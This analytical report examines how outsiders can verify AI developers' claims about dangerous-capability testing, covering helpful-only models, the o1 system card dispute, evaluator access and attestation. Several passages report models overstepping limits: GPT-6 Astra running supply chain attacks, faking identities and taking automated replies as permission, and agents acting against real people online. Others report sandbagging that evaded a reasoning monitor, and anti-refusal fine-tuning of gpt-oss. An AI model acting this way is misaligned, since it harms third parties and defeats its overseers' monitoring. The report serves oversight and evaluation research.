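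Low thresholds do not help if a weak result stops the testing early. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacking challenges in stages and skipped the hardest ones because the model had solved only 4 of 13 at medium difficulty. This saves money, but if poor software had caused those failures, Anthropic would have lost the chance to discover this on the harder challenges. It reduced that risk by testing a helpful-only version and allowing up to 30 attempts.

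A developer can roughly gauge the margin it needs by checking whether its scores have stopped rising. On the harder part of CyberSecEval 2, before Glazunov and Brand removed the easy solution, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with 20 attempts and 0.68 with 40. It scored 0.76 with 20 attempts when they doubled the number of steps in each. A developer that had stopped at 0.60 would have needed a margin of at least 0.16.

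## What the public can and cannot confirm about a closed model

When a developer says it tested a helpful-only version of a closed model, a reader who relies on the result has to accept that the version existed, that it came from the released model or one at least as capable, that it no longer refused requests, that the testers made a serious effort to elicit its abilities, and that the developer reported all the relevant results.

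| Part of the claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The version existed | Its saved weights and the records of its training | The developer |
| It came from the released model or one as capable | A record of which snapshot each version came from; scores for both on the same harmless tests | The developer; the public can test only the released model |
| It no longer refused | Its answers to the dangerous test questions | The developer |
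| The testers made a serious effort at elicitation | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, any fine-tuning data, and transcripts | The developer and any contractors it hired |
| The developer reported all relevant results | A complete log of test runs, ideally with a plan written beforehand | The developer |

Evaluators with special access can see some of this evidence, but the public sees only what the developer publishes. Uncertainty about each part of the claim also compounds. If the five parts are independent, a reader who is 90% confident in each should be only 59% confident in the whole claim (0.9^5).

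Anthropic has clearly made helpful-only models, because the MATS and Anthropic researchers published experiments on helpful-only versions of three Claude models. Those experiments don't show that Anthropic made such a version of a later model, or that it used one in a particular test.

Elicitation is much harder to judge from outside. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler wrote that public reports did not make clear whether the company was keeping its commitment to test versions of its models trained for specific dangerous tasks. Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, quotes him as praising the commitment but adding that if OpenAI was not keeping it, "the public deserves to know". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025) summarises a Financial Times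 report that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's report on o3-mini, for example, included a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for a fine-tuned version of a newer model. Readers could not tell whether OpenAI had run other tests without publishing them.

The last part requires proof that nothing is missing, which published results cannot provide. A developer can also report a result too vaguely to be useful. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of a test in which Claude Opus 4 attacked three simulated networks. Anthropic wrote only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three. Sonnet had already succeeded on two of them, so Opus 4 could have succeeded on all three.

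### What a public API shows

Anyone who queries a closed model through its API is testing the product as deployed. Researchers can measure how often it refuses requests, how well it does on tasks it accepts, and which jailbreaks work on it.

The public cannot find out by querying a closed model whether its developer tested a different model months earlier. Suppose two developers release identical models with identical safeguards, but only one of them first made a helpful-only version and spent a month testing it. The helpful-only version has its own weights, so testing it does not change the released model. Both products will respond to any prompt with the same probabilities, so the public cannot tell them apart by querying them.

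Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives the same result:

odds after the queries = odds before × P(answers | tested) / P(answers | not tested)

The model's responses to queries are equally likely whether or not the developer ran the test, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A reader who thought there was a 70% chance that the developer ran the test should still think so after a million queries.

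Strict safeguards are weak evidence that a developer ran any particular test. The developer may have strengthened them because of that test's results, but could also have done so out of general caution or because of results from an older model. The model's own answers are no better as evidence, because it has no memory of what happened to a separate copy. It can only repeat what its training data or instructions contain about the developer's tests, or make something up.

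Outsiders can still contradict a developer's figures by querying the released model. If a developer reports that its helpful-only version solved 20% of a public test, and outsiders get 60% from the released model, either the helpful-only version was weaker or the people who tested it failed to elicit its full abilities.

When a released model scores lower than its developer claimed, it can be hard for outsiders to tell why. According to *Nobody's Perfect*, a 2025 article from the news site Techstrong, OpenAI's chief research officer said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, when it had a lot of computing time. The research institute Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used better agent software, more computing time or a different selection of problems. Epoch AI could find the gap because OpenAI had named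 both the test and the score, but running the public model could not show what OpenAI had done internally. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a developer keeps its test questions private, as many do for biology.

### The dispute over the o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024. In its system card, the model often scored below o1-preview, the early version it replaced. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, asked publicly what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run its preparedness evaluations, which include its dangerous capability tests, on an earlier snapshot that followed instructions less well. Roon said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

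The blogger Zvi pointed out in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had published the card under o1's name to show whether o1 was safe to release, but the results described a weaker model. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results applied to the released version and had received no substantive answer two days later.

Zvi's account goes beyond the evidence in two places. Roon's posts were about the preparedness evaluations, but Zvi concluded that the refusal and jailbreak tests had not used the released o1 either. He also assumed that METR, whose results were more impressive than OpenAI's, must have tested the final model. METR had an earlier snapshot too, as OpenAI disclosed in the system card. If OpenAI tested the same snapshot, part of the weakness in its results came from poor elicitation rather than the choice of snapshot.

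The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran into similar problems when they jointly tested o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), their version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Even after they adjusted their prompts and helped the model recover from errors, it solved only 36% of the UK institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 46% for the best older model. The institutes warned that a version better suited to tools might do better, and made no claims about other versions. This fits Roon's description, although the institutes do not identify the snapshot they tested.

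Testing the released model instead of a snapshot probably would not have changed OpenAI's decision to release o1. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN risks and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and its policy at the time blocked release only at High or above. Zvi thought o1 might deserve Medium in more categories, but said he would be surprised if it reached High. The same mistake could be serious for a model closer to the threshold, because a snapshot that uses its tools poorly might score below the threshold when the released model would reach it.

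The dispute also affects the scores that OpenAI published for o1 with and without mitigations. These scores came from the preparedness evaluations, so even those for the version without refusals measured the abilities of an earlier model.

Roon's explanation was that fast progress meant OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off their abilities. *Reminder*, a LessWrong post from that December, argues less charitably that safety tests are voluntary and tedious, so researchers who think a model is obviously harmless will cut corners.

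Testing an earlier snapshot can be reasonable if it differs little from the final one. When a former member of OpenAI's technical staff later criticised the practice, the company replied that its snapshots were nearly identical to the released models, as The Decoder reports. OpenAI (2025) gave readers more evidence to judge this in the o3-mini card of January 2025. It named two snapshots and said that they shared a base model, with small improvements in post-training. It also specified that only the outside red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants had used the earlier snapshot. Readers therefore knew which results came from that snapshot, though they still had to trust OpenAI's judgement that those results applied to the final model.

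In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. The timing gives this some support, but extra reasoning time can also raise a score, and only Google knows which weights it was serving.

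### How FAR.AI estimated ability without a helpful-only model

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI wanted to compare ability and refusals in four closed models, but had access only to the released versions. To test dangerous knowledge without triggering the safeguards, they used WMDP-Chem, the set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from their Llama experiment. The closed models almost never refused these questions, so their scores are close to what helpful-only versions would get on the same questions.

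To measure compliance, Bowen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, like those someone developing a chemical weapon might make. They kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, marked as unsafe. An automatic grader based on StrongREJECT judged whether each model had complied.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
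|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o was several times more likely to help. If the cut-off for dangerous knowledge were 60%, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. OpenAI could perhaps offer o1 through an API if it kept the weights secure, and the other two models might be safe even if their weights were published. If the cut-off were 80%, all four models would be acceptable, although GPT-4o's refusals would still be too weak for a more capable successor. Bowen and colleagues stress that this is a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

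The small number of requests also makes the compliance figures imprecise. A rate of 10–15% means that a model complied with only four to six of the 39 requests. For a model that complied with five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 27%, which includes the 20% cut-off that Bowen and colleagues used for compliance. GPT-4o's interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so it was almost certainly more compliant than the others, but the sample is too small to rank the other three.

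The accuracy figures are more reliable, because removing the refusals from the Llama models barely changed their scores on these questions. But the questions only test whether a model can choose the right answer from a list, which is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work.

This method estimates a model's ability, but it can't verify that a developer ran a test it says it ran. FAR.AI used its own questions on the released products, so it would have got the same scores if OpenAI had never made a helpful-only version of o1. The results would still help challenge a false claim that a model lacks an ability. If a developer reported that a helpful-only version had almost no chemistry knowledge, it would have to explain why the public version got 70% of the questions right.

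The workaround requires questions that a model will answer, and these may be getting harder to find. If a model refused as often as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, an outsider could not tell whether it had reached the expert level.

### Whether detailed reports make false claims risky

A developer might reply that readers don't need to verify everything, because a false claim in a detailed report is easy to catch. To go unnoticed, the claim has to agree with the developer's other publications, what customers observe and what employees know. The o1 card provides some evidence for this. Outsiders discovered the problem with it because OpenAI had published scores that looked wrong, and an employee then explained them.

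Gallagher describes two other cases. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but it had published both the limit and the score, so anyone could see the conflict. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex report that it was activating the safeguards required for a model with High cybersecurity ability. On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet its own standard. It blamed ambiguous wording in its policy, and no independent body existed to settle the question.

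In all of these cases, the developer had published something that conflicted with its other statements. A false claim about a helpful-only test might not conflict with anything public. If a developer invented a low score on a private biology test, outsiders would probably find out only if an employee talked or someone got much better results from the released model. The risk of being caught also gives developers a reason to publish less. One reader of Zvi's post made this point about OpenAI, saying it would get bad press for abandoning system cards but could avoid much of the criticism by publishing poor ones.

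The legal risk is small too. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and that the law includes no independent check on whether a company followed its framework.

Published details are most useful when outsiders can check them against their own measurements. If a developer publishes scores for both the released model and the helpful-only version on a public chemistry test, anyone can rerun the test on the released model. A large discrepancy would be a reason to doubt the helpful-only score. Naming the snapshot that produced each result, as OpenAI did for o3-mini, lets readers check whether a score came from the model they can use.

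Precise definitions help because evidence can contradict them. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI defines its pre-mitigation models as research versions trained to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe, without the extra safety training its products receive. An outside tester or former employee who saw such a model refuse could contradict that. A claim that a model was "low-refusal" would be hard to contradict, since almost any refusal rate could fit.

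Developers should also state in advance what result would change their conclusion, and keep old statements available for comparison. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Anthropic once described a set of biology questions as too easy to rule out dangerous ability. In its next report, Anthropic simply wrote that its new models scored below the threshold on that test. Dated corrections make such changes easier to follow. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) lists a September 22 correction to scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, after it found an error in how it had set up the original evaluation.

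Some details, such as the questions in a test about pathogens, would be dangerous to publish. In these cases, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies give their full methods and results confidentially to government institutes, which would then write summaries for the public.

### Unverifiable claims and doubtful ones

The public may lack the evidence to check a claim without having any reason to think it false. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's statement that it tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5, but there is little reason to doubt it. Making such a version takes few resources compared with making the model itself, Anthropic has made them before, and it published separate scores for this one on influence campaigns. The idea that o1's preparedness scores described the released model is doubtful, because an OpenAI employee contradicted it.

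A claim deserves more doubt when the evaluation takes a lot of work or an honest result would hurt the company. Thorough elicitation takes time, and the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. A high score can also delay a release. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. That pressure mainly affects how hard a company looks for dangerous abilities and how it interprets what it finds, so readers have more reason to question those parts of the claim than whether a helpful-only model existed.

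## What outside evaluators with deeper access can confirm

Developers give some outside evaluators access that the public lacks, either to a version of the model with fewer safeguards or to the developer's records. An evaluator who can query a helpful-only model can check directly whether it still refuses. If the model refuses none of 100 dangerous test questions, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about 3% of questions like these.

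The evaluator still can't tell whether the developer ran its own tests on the model it provided. The developer could have tested a version that often refused, then made one that refused less and given that to the evaluator.

### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What the evaluator still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard API | The released model's refusals, and its ability on tasks it accepts | Every part of the claim about a helpful-only test |
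| Filters off | What the model does without its classifiers | Whether a helpful-only version exists |
| Helpful-only model | Whether such a version exists, how often it refuses, and whether it matches the released model on harmless tasks | Whether the developer tested the same version, and how thoroughly |
| Fine-tuning | How far extra training raises the score | How much of this training the developer tried |
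| Internal records | Which snapshot produced each score, how the testers ran it, and which results the developer left out | Whether the records are complete |

Fine-tuning access helps evaluators catch poor elicitation. If an evaluator trains the same version for a week and gets a much higher score than the developer did, the developer's estimate of the worst case was much too low. An evaluator who doesn't beat the developer's score has learned less, because they may have lacked time or skill.

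Only access to internal records can show whether a developer reported all its relevant results. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked at whether nine companies had commissioned independent experts to check the accuracy of their internal dangerous capability evaluations. It found no mention of this from any of them. Outside evaluators usually run their own tests, which give readers a second measurement but don't verify the developer's.

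Illinois's SB 315 partly fills this gap. According to the institute's summary, the law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. But the auditor judges whether the company met its obligations under its safety framework, so a company could pass while running weak tests if its framework allowed them.

### The access that developers say they gave

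The Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers in November 2025. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai said the most access they had given outside testers was to a helpful-only or base model without filters. Google DeepMind's highest level of access was to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off. Anthropic had given early snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, but the comparison does not specify which safeguards those snapshots had. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

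These findings come largely from the companies' own answers to a survey, which is the only source for xAI and Z.ai. OpenAI named nine organisations that had tested GPT-5, so a reader could ask one of them what access it had received. xAI named no evaluators, and Google said only that its evaluators included civil society and commercial organisations.

A company that shared only a base model could also give the same survey answer as one that shared a well-made helpful-only version, even though a base model is not yet an assistant and so may handle long tasks badly. The question was about the highest level of access given to any evaluator, so eight of OpenAI's nine evaluators could have had less.

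The table compares these answers with those in the 2026 index, which covers newer models.

| Developer | Highest access, November 2025 | Longest continuous access | Highest access, summer 2026 | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model | 2–3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Filters off | 3–5 weeks | Filters off | 2–3 weeks |
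| xAI | Helpful-only or base model | More than 5 weeks | Not specified | Not specified |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model | Not specified | No outside testing before release | None |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Helpful-only or base model | Not specified |
| Anthropic | Early snapshots, safeguards not specified | Not specified | Early snapshots, safeguards not specified | Not specified |

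Two of the three strongest claims from 2025 had no equivalent in 2026. xAI did not return the second survey, and its system card describes no outside testing. Z.ai had reported giving evaluators unlimited queries and had named a research academy under China's industry ministry as a partner. It then told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests of its newer model before release. Both answers may be true, since they concern different models, but they show that a company can give deep access for one release and drop it for the next. Meta moved in the other direction, and Google named its evaluators for the first time.

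A few weeks is a short time for careful elicitation, and OpenAI and Google also limit how many queries evaluators can send. Such limits can lower the scores. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing budget changes which tasks it can solve and how capable it appears.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice sets a higher standard than most of these companies reported meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as another, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

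The code calls for "adequate access", such as access to the model's reasoning, its internal activity, and the "model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Evaluators should also get relevant training data, past test results, time and computing power. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission.

Because "fewest" is relative, a company would have to share a helpful-only version to meet that example if it has made one, but otherwise could argue that its filters-off model is the version with the fewest mitigations and that the access provision does not require it to build another. On that reading, Google's filters-off access could be enough if Google had no helpful-only version of Gemini.

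### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI has published several tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes one that AISI ran before the model's release, with its cyber classifiers off. AISI gave the model a security test inside a simulation and checked whether it attacked anything outside its permitted targets. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

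Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state what was in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked.

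A filters-off version suits this test of what the model tends to do, but the result can't confirm anything about OpenAI's helpful-only tests.

OpenAI's and AISI's results for Sol and Astra show why a second set of testers is useful. OpenAI tested whether the models attack systems outside their assigned task by planting tempting targets around very difficult hacking challenges. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In AISI's test, Sol did better than Astra. Both results may be right, because the situations differed, and OpenAI had warned that Astra's zero was limited evidence about other tasks. But someone who had read only OpenAI's figures would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's simulation.

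AISI could not confirm that customers would get the model it tested, because anyone who tests a model before release has to trust the developer on that. AISI noted that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, but a test with the classifiers off cannot show whether those safeguards work. The main limitation, according to AISI, was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

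In December 2026, AISI published a test of models' ability to take over a simulated company network, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes as having strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which implies a success rate of at least about 78% on this network (at 95% confidence).

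The two outlets describe the tested versions as having their safeguards disabled and as lacking the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Either phrase could describe a filters-off configuration or a helpful-only model. The difference hardly matters for the two Astra models, because they always succeeded and so refusals can't have lowered their results. For Sol, it would help to know whether the model ever refused to try.

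The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models fake connections from inside it, and no human defenders were watching. But Help Net Security reports that better agent software, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. Irregular's tests also support OpenAI's claim that Astra was a large advance in hacking. On a set of long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol.

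AISI was less able to judge whether people could detect Astra's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. According to AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card, Astra obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This ability could help Astra hide its intentions. But AISI had limited time and could not complete any tests in which the model worked as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries AISI was supposed to receive were missing. AISI therefore made no claim about how well monitoring works on Astra overall.

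Complete access to Astra's reasoning might not have been enough either. When OpenAI instructed Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

### The danger of testing with fewer safeguards

Giving outside evaluators a less guarded model has risks. AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models and found that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations. It stressed that the testers were using configurations with reduced safeguards, unlike those its customers get.

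Keeping the tests in-house would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures in their own evaluations, including the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A developer could still cite these incidents as a reason to keep outside evaluators out, but better isolation would help wherever the tests take place. On October 1, AISI described changes to the security of its own evaluations and acknowledged that work remained.

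### Who decides what evaluators can publish

Evaluators with deep access usually accept limits on what they can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators can freely publish tests of a released model, but need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, which fall under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also decides what appears in its system cards, though it sends evaluators its summaries to check for factual errors. Government evaluators prefer to keep some findings private. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it reviews and possibly redacts their work.

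Google DeepMind keeps more control over how outside findings are reported. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own staff rated the severity of the evaluators' findings and wrote the reports, according to the Future of Life Institute. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it again published its own summary. Readers of these summaries know that outsiders did some testing, but not whether they agree with the conclusions.

These conditions do not always prevent bad news from being published. METR published its full report on GPT-5, and AISI's account of Astra's supply chain attacks appeared 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. But when an evaluator publishes nothing, it is hard to tell whether it found nothing worrying or the developer withheld permission.

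Payment could also influence what evaluators write. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and Google pays its evaluators for their time. Both companies say payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator that hopes for more work may still avoid offending a client. The government institutes and METR are therefore especially useful, because OpenAI reports no financial ties with them beyond free use of its models.

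### Why limited-access releases don't settle the question

Vetted customers can use some models that the public can't, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. They can learn a good deal about how the model behaves without the extra classifiers on Fable 5.1, the public version. But Mythos 5.1 still has its trained refusals and is a separate model from Anthropic's helpful-only one, so customers learn no more about tests of the helpful-only model by using it than they would by using a public API.

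Trusted users can sometimes check a developer's other claims. Approved defenders have the same level of access to Astra that OpenAI used for its published cybersecurity scores, so they could rerun any public tests and compare the results. They could not check the biology scores that OpenAI got from a helpful-only version this way.

### How attested evaluation would work

An attested evaluation would prove to outsiders that a particular model got a particular score, without giving them the model. It relies on a fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.

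The developer would first publish the fingerprint of its helpful-only model. It would then load the weights, the test questions and the testing software into secure hardware, a processor that hides its contents even from the people who operate it. The hardware would calculate a fingerprint for each of the three, run the test and sign a statement of this form:

signed(weights fingerprint, software fingerprint, questions fingerprint, score)

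Creating the signature requires a secret key built into the hardware, and anyone can check it with a matching public key from the manufacturer. An evaluator could supply encrypted questions so that the developer could not train the model on them beforehand.

A developer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. Readers would not have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than the calculation itself, which is a serious obstacle for a large model that works on a task for hours.

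Attestation would show that the weights existed when the test ran, and it could also establish the model's refusal rate if the questions included harmful requests. If the developer also attested the servers that customers use, readers could check whether a published score came from the released model, which would have resolved the dispute over o1. A helpful-only version always has a different fingerprint from the released model, so linking the two would require an attested record of the training that turned one into the other.

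Selective reporting would be harder to prevent. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 40 tasks on every run of a test. If the developer runs the test 20 times and publishes only the lowest score, that score will be about 35% on average instead of 50%, and its signature will still be valid. Counting the runs for each fingerprint would not stop this, because the developer could change one weight slightly to get a new fingerprint and restart the count. To prevent it, the developer would have to commit to a testing plan in advance, and somebody would have to check that it ran no tests elsewhere.

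Attestation also cannot prove that elicitation was good. GPT-4 Turbo scored very differently on Meta's memory-flaw tasks with the original prompt and with Naptime, and secure hardware would have signed either score. The signed statement would identify the software, so experts who could read its code might notice that the model had no debugger or only one attempt. They would still need access to the model and time to try better methods to find out how much those limits had lowered the score.

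## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone change and share them. It published the malicious fine-tuning study by Wallace and colleagues the same day. The study covers the larger model and describes the elicitation in much more detail than most developers' reports on closed models.

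Wallace and colleagues objected to how earlier developers had estimated the harm an open-weight model could do. Google and Meta, for example, had reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. Wallace and colleagues therefore studied how dangerous gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity, and whether it would give attackers anything that existing models did not. They did not fine-tune it for AI research because it was far from OpenAI's High threshold in that area, and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

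### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on harmful tasks, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars ("7 figures"). But the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

The budget is large enough to make that last limit less clear. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of $2 per hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The main things this attacker lacks are probably the expertise, the data and the money for failed experiments.

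Wallace and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers would have software this good, so in this respect the study probably overstates what they could do.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, who could not carry out this kind of training themselves. But they could use a model that a skilled group had trained and published. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights. This case was outside the review because OpenAI had not asked METR to consider groups with more resources than the assumed attacker.

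### Two kinds of training

The anti-refusal training brought refusals close to 0%. In the domain training, OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had improved earlier models' scores. They combined public biology questions with OpenAI's own datasets, including one on practical laboratory know-how. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

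OpenAI tested three versions of gpt-oss: the released model, a version with only the anti-refusal training, and the fully tuned version. Readers can see how much of any increase in score came from removing refusals and how much came from the further training. Few reports on closed models allow this comparison.

### Biology results

OpenAI compared the tuned model's scores with those of human experts on four main tests.

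| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that specialists know from experience | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Fix errors in published laboratory protocols | 54%; 42% for the median expert | Below both |
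| TroubleshootingBench | Fix errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below |

Removing refusals had the clearest effect on the Gryphon questions, which ask directly about making and using biological weapons. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the tuned model scored above the expert baseline.

The other three tests use harmless questions, which the released model rarely refused, so its weakness at fixing protocols reflected a lack of ability. The extra training did not bring it up to the experts' level. TroubleshootingBench is good evidence of this because PhD scientists wrote its protocols from their own laboratory work, and the model could not find them online.

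The tacit-knowledge result depends on the choice of baseline. None of the models OpenAI tested reached the 80% baseline, but all of them passed the 63% baseline. A developer that used the lower baseline as its cut-off would have concluded that gpt-oss had expert-level knowledge.

The tuned model scored below a helpful-only version of o3 on every main test except the tacit-knowledge test, where accounts differ. Wallace and colleagues put the tuned model one point ahead of o3, while OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss was 1.2 points behind OpenAI's frontier closed model. A gap this small could be noise, whichever model is ahead.

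SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests on pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that SecureBio also allowed to browse the web. In its broader assessment, which included manual red-teaming, SecureBio still rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

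Wallace and colleagues also tried using more computing power for each answer. They had several copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the scores.

Filtering the training data had surprisingly little effect. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of removing dangerous material altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training-data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

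### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, including some at high-school and university level, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model had a terminal with security tools, and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions.

The tuned model did slightly better than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, while the model card reports that none did.

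They then tried other ways to raise the scores. They trained the model on successful solutions from an earlier OpenAI model, and they let it propose several next commands and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

More attempts would help, but the model would need a lot of them. Wallace and colleagues extended the pass@*k* formula to allow for the fact that repeated attempts often fail for the same reason:

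pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α describes how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts give the same chance of success as 10 independent ones. Fitting this formula to their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system probably could not do so unnoticed.

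### Why removing refusals mattered only in biology

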